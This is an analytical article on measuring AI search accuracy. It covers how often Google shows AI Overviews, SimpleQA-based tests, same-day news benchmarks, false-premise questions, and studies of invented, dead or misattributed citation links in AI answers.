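The best recent evidence on when Google shows an Overview comes from Xu and colleagues. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected daily trending searches across 19 topics from the US version of Google Trends. They entered 55,393 queries into Google from a server in Virginia, using a fresh browser each time so earlier searches could not affect the results. The study took place after Gemini 3 became the default for Overviews and before Hydrogen arrived.

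An Overview appeared for 7,583 queries, or 13.7%. Removing repeated queries raised the rate to 16.0%. The form of the query made a large difference:

| Type of query | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| All queries | 13.7% |
| Questions | 64.7% |
| Other queries | 9.5% |
| Questions starting with "how" | 84.3% |
| Questions starting with "who" | 47.9% |
| Two words, not a question | 3.4% |
| Six or more words, not a question | 38.7% |

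By these rates, someone who types "How long is the ferry to Pellow Island?" will probably get an Overview, while someone who types "Pellow ferry" probably won't. This fits Google's stated aim of adding an Overview where a summary helps more than a list of links. Because the rate varies with how a query is worded, the 13.7% figure depends heavily on the sample. Trending searches are often the names of teams or people in the news, and in this sample 41% of queries had two words and just over half were about sport. Xu and colleagues caution that their sample may not represent Google's overall traffic, and the rate for an ordinary user could be quite different.

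The rates by topic only partly fit Google's stated caution about sensitive topics. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of queries about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government, both below average, which Xu and colleagues see as consistent with Google's policy. But the rates for sport (9.8%) and travel (8.7%) were similar, and neither topic is especially sensitive. The low rate for politics may partly reflect searches for politicians' names, which are short and rarely phrased as questions.

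The rate for health queries was 26.6%, almost twice the average, despite the restrictions Google added in 2024. The exact figure is uncertain because only 278 of the queries were about health, and trending health searches may differ from the questions patients ask about symptoms. Even so, the rate is too high for Google to have anything close to a general ban on answering health questions, though it may be blocking particular kinds.

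Google also appears to apply its policy on current events more loosely than its wording suggests. The company says Overviews may not appear where up-to-the-minute accuracy matters. Yet the rate rose to 32.1% on 2 April, when searches about the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission were trending. It was 22.3% on 16 March, a day of searches about the Oscars and college basketball. Many of those searches may have been safe questions about schedules or past winners, so the daily rates alone don't show whether Google answered questions it shouldn't have.

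### Why withholding answers complicates comparisons

Withholding some answers reduces errors because a system is wrong more often on some questions than on others. Suppose a system is right on 95% of 900 ordinary questions and 50% of 100 hard ones. If it answers everything, it makes 95 mistakes and scores 90.5%. If it identifies the hard questions and withholds answers to them, it makes 45 mistakes in 900 answers and scores 95%. The model itself is no better, and users lose 50 correct answers along with the 50 wrong ones. That loss is probably acceptable for questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer could cause harm.

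The benefit of withholding Overviews depends on whether the system can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Outsiders can't test this directly because they never see the Overviews that Google withholds. Xu and colleagues compared how often Overviews appeared in each topic with how well the cited pages supported them, and found no statistically significant relationship. But with only 19 topics, the comparison could easily have missed one, and it could not show whether Google picks the right questions to answer within a topic.

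Comparing Google with an engine that always answers can unfairly favor either one, depending on how the tester treats the questions Google left unanswered. For example, a rival with an identical model might answer all 1,000 questions and score 90.5%. Google would score 95% if the tester ignored its unanswered questions, but 85.5% (855 correct out of 1,000) if the tester counted them as failures. Scoring both engines only on the 900 questions they both answered gives the correct result, a tie, but leaves out the hard questions on which users may most need to know how the rival performs. A fair report therefore needs to state at least how often each engine answered and how often those answers were right.

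AI Mode is easier than AI Overviews to compare with ChatGPT search or Perplexity. In March 2025, Google said AI Mode would answer far more queries than AI Overviews, but would still show ordinary web results when the system had low confidence in its response, particularly on current events. A tester who uses AI Mode gets fewer questions without an AI answer, but measures a different product from the one that appears above Google's ordinary results.

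## Whether the answer is true

Answer accuracy is the share of answers that are true. To measure it, a tester needs questions with known answers, a rule for deciding whether a reply matches the known one, and a rule for scoring refusals to answer. Each of these choices can change a product's score by more than the gap between the leading products.

### What SimpleQA counts as correct

The best-known test of AI Overviews used SimpleQA, the OpenAI question set on which you.com also reports its scores. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built the set. One person wrote each question with its answer, a second answered it independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed. Every question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. To make the set hard, the writers tried each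 question on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong. The final set has 4,326 questions, including one about whom the British linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985.

A language model then compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A reply that gives the right name but adds a wrong one as a possibility counts as incorrect.

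The way a test scores refusals can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's original test, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined 1%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35%. But of the questions that each model attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o only about 38%. If a tester deducts a point for every wrong answer, Claude scores −7 and GPT-4o −23 per 100 questions. Which score is fairer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Both models are long out of date, but the same problem arises with any engine that sometimes withholds an answer, as Google does with AI Overviews.

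SimpleQA also grades only the fact the question asks for, but search engines usually add others. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an Overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball pitcher Dick Drago but the wrong date. A grader would mark that answer correct if the question asked only for his age.

### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to run the SimpleQA questions through Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. According to the Times article, which The Star republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. The share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

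Oumi's software typed each question into Google, expanded the Overview and took a screenshot, which another program turned into text. If no Overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. It then collected the passages the Overview linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the answer with the reference answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

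The numbers are based on fewer questions than the press reports suggest. Oumi searched for all 4,326, but Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the company analysed an Overview only if every link pointed to a specific passage that its software could find. That left 1,609 questions in February, a little over a third of the set, and they may have been easier or harder than the rest. The retries may also have added Overviews that Google often doesn't show.

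Oumi had only 158 questions for a like-for-like comparison of the two models. Accuracy on those questions rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight answers. The gain is similar to the one in the headline figures, but its exact size is uncertain.

The 37% and 56% also come from these 158 questions. Webb presents them as shares of all Overviews, including wrong ones, but the Times described them as shares of correct answers. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. Either way, the increase is about 30 Overviews out of 158, which is too many to be due to chance.

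The larger February set gives a similar picture:

| Result for 1,609 Overviews, February 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 52% |
| Incorrect | 9% |

The cited passages supported 67% of 4,876 claims, but only 39% of the same Overviews passed, because one unsupported claim was enough to fail an Overview and each contained about three claims on average. If each of three claims independently had a two-thirds chance of support, only 30% of Overviews would pass. An unsupported side detail also lowers the all-or-nothing score as much as an unsupported answer to the question itself.

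Accuracy rose while support fell, possibly because Gemini 3 absorbed more facts in training. A model can answer correctly from its training even when the linked passages are useless. Oumi's data cannot confirm this explanation, because Google doesn't reveal what text the model received. Training also cannot account for all the correct answers. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 working alone gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and Google says that AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results.

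The mistakes that the Times reported are of different kinds. In one, the Overview had poor evidence and chose the wrong year. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, it answered 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening the next day. The Overview linked to three pages: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella that gave no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987.

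In other cases, AI Overviews found a good page but still gave a wrong answer. They linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma among its 165 inductees, but said there was no record of his induction. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, they found the right tourism website but named the Neuse instead of the Little River, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

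### What Google's objections would change

Google said the study had "serious holes". In its fuller statement, which Ortiz quotes in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, the company objected that SimpleQA is full of errors, that one AI graded another, and that the questions do not resemble real searches.

**Errors in SimpleQA** could account for a sizeable part of the 9% of answers marked wrong. When OpenAI gave 1,000 random questions to a third person, it found real problems with 2.8% of them, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagreed. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and AI Overviews gave the true answer each time, its accuracy would rise from 91% to about 94%. That is about the most a 3% error rate could add, and the gain could be smaller because a wrong reference answer can also make a false answer look correct.

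Google's own researchers found a somewhat larger effect. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, dropped or corrected questions on which sources conflicted, and accepted a range of values for some numerical answers. The steps that dealt with conflicting sources and numbers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without search from 54.0 to 58.4. The same 4.4-point gain would put AI Overviews at about 95%, but this estimate is rough because of how the questions were selected. When the researchers removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, they had preferred to keep questions that leading models failed. Models can all fail a question because its reference answer is wrong, so this selection may have raised the share of wrong reference answers.

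Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the original and cleaned sets are within about three points of each other. But the scores could be similar even if errors in the original set matter, because after cleaning it, Haas and colleagues removed questions that all the leading models could answer. This brought Gemini 2.5 Pro's score back down to 55.6, close to its original 55.1.

**The AI grader** probably changed the accuracy figure less. Comparing a short answer with a reference is easy, and when Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, they disagreed with their grader on two. Longer replies are harder to grade. Haas and colleagues graded the same replies repeatedly and found that the verdict often varied when a reply gave an approximate number or said that the information did not exist. The Yo-Yo Ma answer said that the information did not exist, and a grader might reasonably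 call it either false or a failure to answer.

The support figures depend more on the grader, because deciding whether a passage backs a sentence takes more judgement. Oumi checked HallOumi by hand on 25 accurate Overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but the sample is too small to rule out a higher error rate.

The objection that SimpleQA's **questions are untypical** is the hardest to quantify. The test contains 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third of its answers are dates. Few people search for such things. Ordinary factual searches are probably easier, because the question writers chose questions that a GPT model had failed. Maarten Sap, a language-technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid", but said that outside evaluations are essential.

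However, real searches include difficult questions of kinds that SimpleQA leaves out, such as those about recent events. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, searched Google to find out when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google displayed an Overview stating that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it. SimpleQA could not include that question because its writers had to choose facts that people could look up by the end of 2023. It also contains no requests for medical advice, where mistakes can do more harm.

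Oumi's result is therefore good evidence that AI Overviews correctly answered between 91% and 95% of a particular set of obscure factual questions. It does not measure the accuracy of Google searches in general, or show that Google trails you.com, which advertises 95.17% on SimpleQA. Because you.com ran its own test and Oumi excluded nearly two-thirds of the questions, a four-point gap is weak evidence of which product is better.

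The Decoder points out that the study also did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results. Someone who opened the Wikipedia page on the Marley museum would have found the same two conflicting years.

The products have also changed. The 91% figure applies to the February version of Google's Overviews. Google released Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, and since November Gemini 4 Hydrogen has written the Overviews for the hardest questions.

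### How many errors an hour?

The Times article says that Google gives "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The figure is searches per hour multiplied by the share of searches that show an Overview and by the share of Overviews that are wrong.

The first figure, Google's search volume, is fairly reliable. Google (2025) reports more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) traces the number to internal data from January 2025, so the current total may be higher. Nine per cent of 571 million is about 51 million. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to 10% and got more than 57 million.

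Both results assume that every search produces an Overview, which is false. Estimates of the true share vary widely:

- Xu and colleagues saw an Overview on 13.7% of trending queries in spring 2026.
- Pew Research Center (2025) found an AI summary on 18% of the Google searches in its March 2025 study. The share was 8% for searches of one or two words and 53% for those of ten or more.
- Similarweb's estimate rose from about 15% to 43%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing*.

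EMARKETER's *Post-purchase searches top Google AI Overview rates across the funnel* reports a much higher rate, 86.7% in April 2026, but its sample consisted of commercial and buying-intent searches, so the figure does not represent Google searches as a whole.

The table repeats the calculation with Oumi's error rate and with half of it, in case ordinary questions are easier than SimpleQA's.

| Share of searches with an Overview | Errors an hour if 9% are wrong | Errors an hour if 4.5% are wrong |
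|---|---|---|
| 100% (the assumption behind the headline) | 51 million | 26 million |
| 43% (Similarweb) | 22 million | 11 million |
| 18% (Pew Research Center) | 9 million | 5 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 7 million | 4 million |

To reach 20 million errors an hour at a 9% error rate, Google would have to show an Overview on about 39% of searches. "Tens of millions" therefore holds only if the highest of these three estimates is right and real searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions. "Millions" is a much safer claim, because even at the lowest display rate, an error rate of 1.3% would produce a million wrong answers an hour.

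One published version of the calculation did allow, at least implicitly, for searches without an Overview. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a maximum of 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. With a 9% error rate, that total implies that half of all searches show an Overview.

These totals count a wrong founding date and a wrong drug dose equally, and they include Overviews that nobody read, so they don't measure harm.

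### Accuracy on the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on same-day news from 9 to 22 February 2026. Same-day news includes the changing facts that SimpleQA excludes, and memory is less useful for answering questions about it because the events happened after the models' training ended.

Each day for 14 days, the researchers collected articles from six BBC News services: US and Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day from each service's articles, in the language of the articles and with five possible answers per question. The researchers put the resulting 2,100 questions to six models through the companies' APIs, with each company's own web search switched on, and collected 12,600 answers. The last column of the table shows the results of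 a separate test, which used English questions containing a false detail.

| Model | Released | All six services | US and Canada | Hindi | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% | 46% |
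| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini, search version | March 2025 | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | Not tested |

At these rates, a user of Gemini 3 Flash would get an error about once in 22 questions and a user of GPT-5 about once in seven. The difference between first and second place is much less meaningful. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, which may have helped it slightly, and Suzgun and colleagues warn against reading much into gaps of about one point.

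The comparison was also somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Google's two models were less than three months old at the start of the test, whereas GPT-5 was six months old and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2. The scores reflect the market in February 2026. Since then, Google has made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in AI Mode, OpenAI has reached GPT-6.2, and Anthropic has released Claude Sonnet 5. The test covered models with search, accessed through APIs, and did not include AI Overviews, AI Mode, Perplexity or you.com.

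Multiple choice made the task easier. On 6 April 2026 the researchers gave the models one day's questions both with and without the answer options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three LLM judges graded the answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 points, GPT-5 about 15 and GPT-4o mini about 22, but the ranking stayed the same. Subtracting these losses from the February scores would put Gemini 3 Pro at about 83% and GPT-5 at about 70%. These estimates are rough because the losses were measured on a single day, and Gemini 3 Pro's on only 100 questions.

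Answer options help because a model can rule some of them out or guess from background knowledge. With web search switched off, the models answered 51 to 61% of the English questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Search raised accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4 depended on search most, making 0.8 errors a day out of 25 questions with it and 12.2 without it.

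Across the six models, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between how often a model cited sources and how accurate its answers were. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its responses and ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 84.7% and ranked third.

### Most errors began with the search

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the system had failed to find relevant content. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Together these retrieval problems made up 71.5% of the errors. Misreading the correct page accounted for only 3.3%.

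This suggests that better search would improve accuracy more than better reading. But the language model can cause retrieval failures as well as the search index, because it often writes the search queries and chooses which pages to use. All three judges agreed on the cause in only 54.5% of cases, so the percentages are approximate.

Some of the errors are also debatable. According to a BBC article, the television drama *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers over its run. Grok 4 found each season's figures on Wikipedia, calculated an average of 4.95 million and chose "five million". The test marked this wrong because it scored answers against the BBC article. In another 9.2% of errors, the model had the right information but didn't give its answer in the required form. GPT-5 once submitted option A and then explained that D was correct, so a person reading the explanation would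 have learned the right answer.

Retrieval also seems to explain most of the weakness in Hindi. Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9 to 91.3% for the other five services. Even without GPT-4o mini, the error rate in Hindi was about 16%, compared with 5 to 8% for the other services, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

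The models wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English pages. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who came from India. The figure in the BBC Hindi article was 7%, but a model found a range of 10 to 12% on an English-language industry site and answered 10%. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

The gap may be smaller for users in India. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the results. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, on which the models did worse in every language. Among stories on the same topic, the gap was smaller but did not disappear. Publishers' restrictions on AI crawlers may also have affected which models could find the BBC's reporting.

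### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember a detail when they search. Someone might ask, "Why did the Pellow Island ferry ban dogs?" when it never did. A good answer would correct the mistake rather than invent a reason for the ban.

To test this, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 English news questions. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article attributed the figure, 53%, to the Center for Progressive Reform. The researchers added a sixth answer option, "Insufficient information to answer".

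The four models tested scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions. With the false details added, Grok 4's score fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%, close to the 17% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

Noticing the mistake and choosing the right option were partly separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro flagged or corrected 80% of the false premises but chose the right option only 55% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 78% and 46%. Grok 4 noticed only 59% of them but chose the right option 70% of the time because, according to the researchers, it found the correct facts without recognising that the question was misleading.

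The scores probably exaggerate the danger from models that detect the error. The study counted an answer as correct only if the model chose none of the factual options. Claude failed a question if it explained that the attribution was wrong but then picked 53%, even though its explanation would have warned the user. GPT-5's result is more worrying because it usually gave no warning. Still, the test covers four days of English news and mistakes that the researchers planted, so it shows how the models can fail but doesn't measure how often ordinary users will mislead them.

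## Whether the cited page exists and is the right one

To check an answer, a user has to open its links. Suppose an AI search engine says that the Pellow Island ferry takes 40 minutes and cites the ferry company's timetable, with a link. The model may have invented the address, or the page may have disappeared when the company redesigned its website. The link may also open a different page, such as the company's home page or a travel blog that copied the times in 2022.

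Each fault needs a different remedy. Developers can prevent invented addresses by letting the model cite only pages that the search returned. Dead addresses usually come from an out-of-date search index, so developers have to refresh the index or test each link before showing it. Links to the wrong page are the hardest to catch automatically because they still open a real page.

### Invented and dead addresses

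Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited web addresses lead to a page. They used answers that the makers of DeepResearch Bench had collected from 23 AI systems on 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They analysed ten of these systems, all from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the comparison does not cover you.com or Perplexity.

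Their program requested each address. If the server returned an error or did not respond, the program looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A failed address counted as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not.

This test can err in both directions. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so a real page that disappeared before it was archived would count as hallucinated. Some websites redirect wrong addresses to their home page, so an invented address can appear to work. Many academic publishers also turn away automated visitors with a 403 error. Rao and colleagues did not count those errors as failures, and when they reopened a sample in a real browser, 99.7% of the pages were not dead. Missing archive copies raise the measured hallucination rates by an unknown amount, so Rao and colleagues' description of these rates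 as conservative lower bounds is too strong.

| System | Addresses checked | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
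| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, search version | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, search version | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The range of 3 to 13% leaves out three systems whose addresses were all classified as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues took that result as a sign that those systems had not really searched the web.

The two deep research systems together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran an ordinary search. The gap comes entirely from Google's Gemini, which supplied almost three-quarters of the deep research addresses and so dominates the average. OpenAI's deep research mode invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the ordinary search models. The data show that one deep research product invented many addresses in 2025, but not that deep research in general makes the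 problem worse.

Long reports contain more bad links. Gemini's deep research mode cited about 113 links per report, so at these rates a typical report had about 21 failed links, 15 of them apparently invented. OpenAI's mode cited about 41 links per report, of which about four failed.

The split between stale and hallucinated addresses also gives a clue to how a system works. About two-thirds of the failed links in OpenAI's deep research reports had once been real pages, which suggests that the system took them from an out-of-date search index. The four smaller OpenAI samples contained about 110 failed links in total, none with an archived copy. Rao and colleagues think those models may have written addresses without using search results, but they could not inspect the systems to check. A user gets an error page either way, but can still read a stale page in the archive.

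Newer systems may invent fewer web addresses. Amani and colleagues found a rate of 1 to 2%, and Chen and Koudas found none. Neither study used the same questions as Rao and colleagues, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

### Why Gemini came last on one test and first on another

Rao and colleagues ran a second test with ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. They put the questions to three newer or updated models with search and reported the share of addresses that failed for any reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest share, 4.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 8.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 9.4%. In the first test, 18.5% of the addresses from Gemini's deep research mode had failed, the highest share among the ten tested.

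Most of this reversal comes from comparing two different products. In the first test, 18.5% of the addresses from Gemini's deep research mode failed, compared with 5.9% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search. Other differences between the tests account for the further drop to 4.2%. Rao and colleagues suspect that a system writing a long report blends parts of addresses it has seen into plausible new ones. OpenAI's deep research mode may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited.

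The two tests also collected addresses differently. The first extracted them from the model's written answer, where invented addresses can easily appear. The second, ExpertQA, took them from the records of search results and sources that each company's API returns with the answer. Those records should contain only pages that the search tool found, so ExpertQA mostly measures how many dead pages are in the index and is weak evidence that Gemini invents fewer addresses than its rivals. In the first test, which could detect invented addresses, the Claude models did slightly better than Gemini with search.

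These records may also include pages the model looked at but never cited, which could explain why GPT-5.1 averaged 46 addresses per question and Gemini only 11. Reddit pages made up 18% of GPT-5.1's total. Reddit blocks rapid automated checks, so Rao and colleagues opened some of its pages by hand, found that they worked, and counted all Reddit pages as working. Without Reddit, GPT-5.1's failure rate rises to 10.4% and it falls behind Claude.

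Failure rates also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude's links failed, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini's. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages may move or disappear more often because guidelines change, but that cannot explain why Claude's links failed about three times as often as Gemini's on the same questions.

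### Letting a model test its own links

A dead link is easy to detect before the user sees it. Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line tool that a model can call while preparing its answer. The tool requests an address and reports one of four results: the page is live, it is dead but archived, it probably never existed, or its status is unknown. The model can then replace a bad link and check the new one.

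Three models answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions with this tool:

| Model | Failed links without the tool | Failed links with it | Links the tool could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but "under 1%" includes only the links the tool could confirm as broken. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unclassified links from the earlier ExpertQA test in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, the true failure rates with the tool were between about 1% and 3%.

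The exact size of the reduction is also uncertain. GPT-5.1's starting rate was almost twice its rate in the larger ExpertQA test, although urlhealth counts fewer kinds of error as failures. A separate breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's proposed addresses as probably hallucinated, compared with 0.6% in the table, perhaps because the breakdown includes links that the model later replaced.

A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, gained much less in a preliminary experiment. It called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 48 hallucinated addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed. A developer using a small model would probably do better to delete flagged links with ordinary software than to rely on the model to act on the warnings.

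The tool also does not read the pages. A model replacing a dead timetable link could choose the ferry company's home page, which would pass the check without helping the passenger.

### Tracing an excerpt to its article

Testing whether a link leads to the right page is easiest when there is only one right page. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University designed such a test in February 2025 and published it in March as CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers copied an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked eight AI search tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

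The researchers graded the responses by hand on whether the article, the publisher and the address were right. Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The results that CJR describes for each tool measure different things and so do not form a complete ranking:

| Tool | Result on 200 excerpts |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 37% answered incorrectly |
| Perplexity Pro | More right answers than the free version, but also more wrong ones |
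| ChatGPT search | 134 articles misidentified (67%) |
| DeepSeek | Wrong source credited 115 times (58%) |
| Copilot | Declined more questions than it answered |
| Gemini | One completely correct response |
| Grok 2 | Often linked to the publisher's home page |
| Grok 3 (beta) | 94% answered incorrectly |

Bad links explain much of Grok 3's score. Of its 200 responses, 154 contained a citation that led to an error page, and Grok often gave a made-up address even when it had identified the article correctly. More than half of Gemini's responses also cited invented or broken addresses. The Tow Center did not count invented and broken addresses separately, but most of the broken ones were probably invented, because Google could still find the original articles.

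Other links worked but led to a republished copy of the article. Perplexity Pro cited copies for three of the ten Texas Tribune excerpts, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article. A reader can check a quotation just as well against a faithful copy, so this fault mainly harms the publisher, which loses credit and visitors.

The tools also rarely indicated when they could not find the answer. ChatGPT never declined to answer, and only 15 of its 200 responses expressed doubt. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave both more right and more wrong answers than the free ones because they declined less often. As with SimpleQA, the ranking therefore depends on how the tester scores refusals.

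CJR acknowledges that tracing an excerpt is an unusual use of an AI search engine. Someone who asks how long the Pellow Island ferry takes can get a good answer from the ferry company, the harbour authority or a local newspaper, but a user who pastes in a sentence from that newspaper and asks where it came from needs one particular page. An engine that rewrites the request as new search queries may lose the exact wording that identifies the page, while a conventional search engine can match it directly. A tool could therefore fail most of the Tow Center's queries and still answer ordinary questions well, with suitable sources.

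When the tools could not find the right page, most of them supplied another page or made up an address, and this behaviour carries over to ordinary use. The test gives only a rough idea of how often it happens, because the researchers ran each query once and deliberately chose publishers with different policies towards AI companies, including some that blocked the tools' crawlers.

The 60% figure comes from a difficult task in early 2025, and the companies have since replaced the versions the Tow Center tested, so it should not be quoted as a current error rate for AI search.

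### Sourcing faults in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants with questions that people actually ask. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in 14 languages in May and June 2025, and journalists rated 2,709 of them.

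Besides checking whether cited pages existed, the journalists marked an answer down for "sourcing" if the cited page did not contain the claim, if the answer gave no source, or if it credited a broadcaster without a link confirming the credit.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problem of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
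| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the significant sourcing problems. Without it, the overall rate would fall from 31% to about 18%. Each assistant had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers, so Gemini was about as accurate as the other three, but its sourcing problems made its answers much harder for users to check.

The main reason was that 42% of Gemini's answers did not link to any specific page. A study that only tests whether links work would miss this fault. Rao and colleagues found that just 5.4% of the addresses cited by Gemini 2.5 Flash failed. According to the BBC, Gemini ran on the same model in its part of the EBU test.

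In 54% of its answers, Gemini also attributed information to a broadcaster, using phrases such as "according to", but linked to a different organisation or to nothing. None of the other assistants did this in more than 4% of answers. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed its explanation to CBC News, but its five links led to other organisations.

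The questions may have encouraged this behaviour, because each one began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". The EBU suggests that Gemini may have named the requested source without finding its pages. Few people add such an instruction to a search, so the 72% is probably higher than the rate ordinary users encountered. But the other assistants received the same instruction and handled it much better.

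The broadcasters also found all the faults that a link can have:

- **Invented addresses.** ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced plausible links to pages that did not exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on controversial subjects.
- **Irrelevant pages.** ChatGPT said in May 2025 that Francis was still pope and linked to the Wikipedia article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Perplexity attached nine links to an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico but used only three. The others included an article on a mumps outbreak in 2012.
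- **Outdated pages.** Copilot said that a trial of a bird flu vaccine was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.
- **Unsuitable pages.** Perplexity based part of an answer about why people hate Tesla on a satirical column, without mentioning that it was satire. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports.

The report does not count how often each of these happened, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate of invented addresses.

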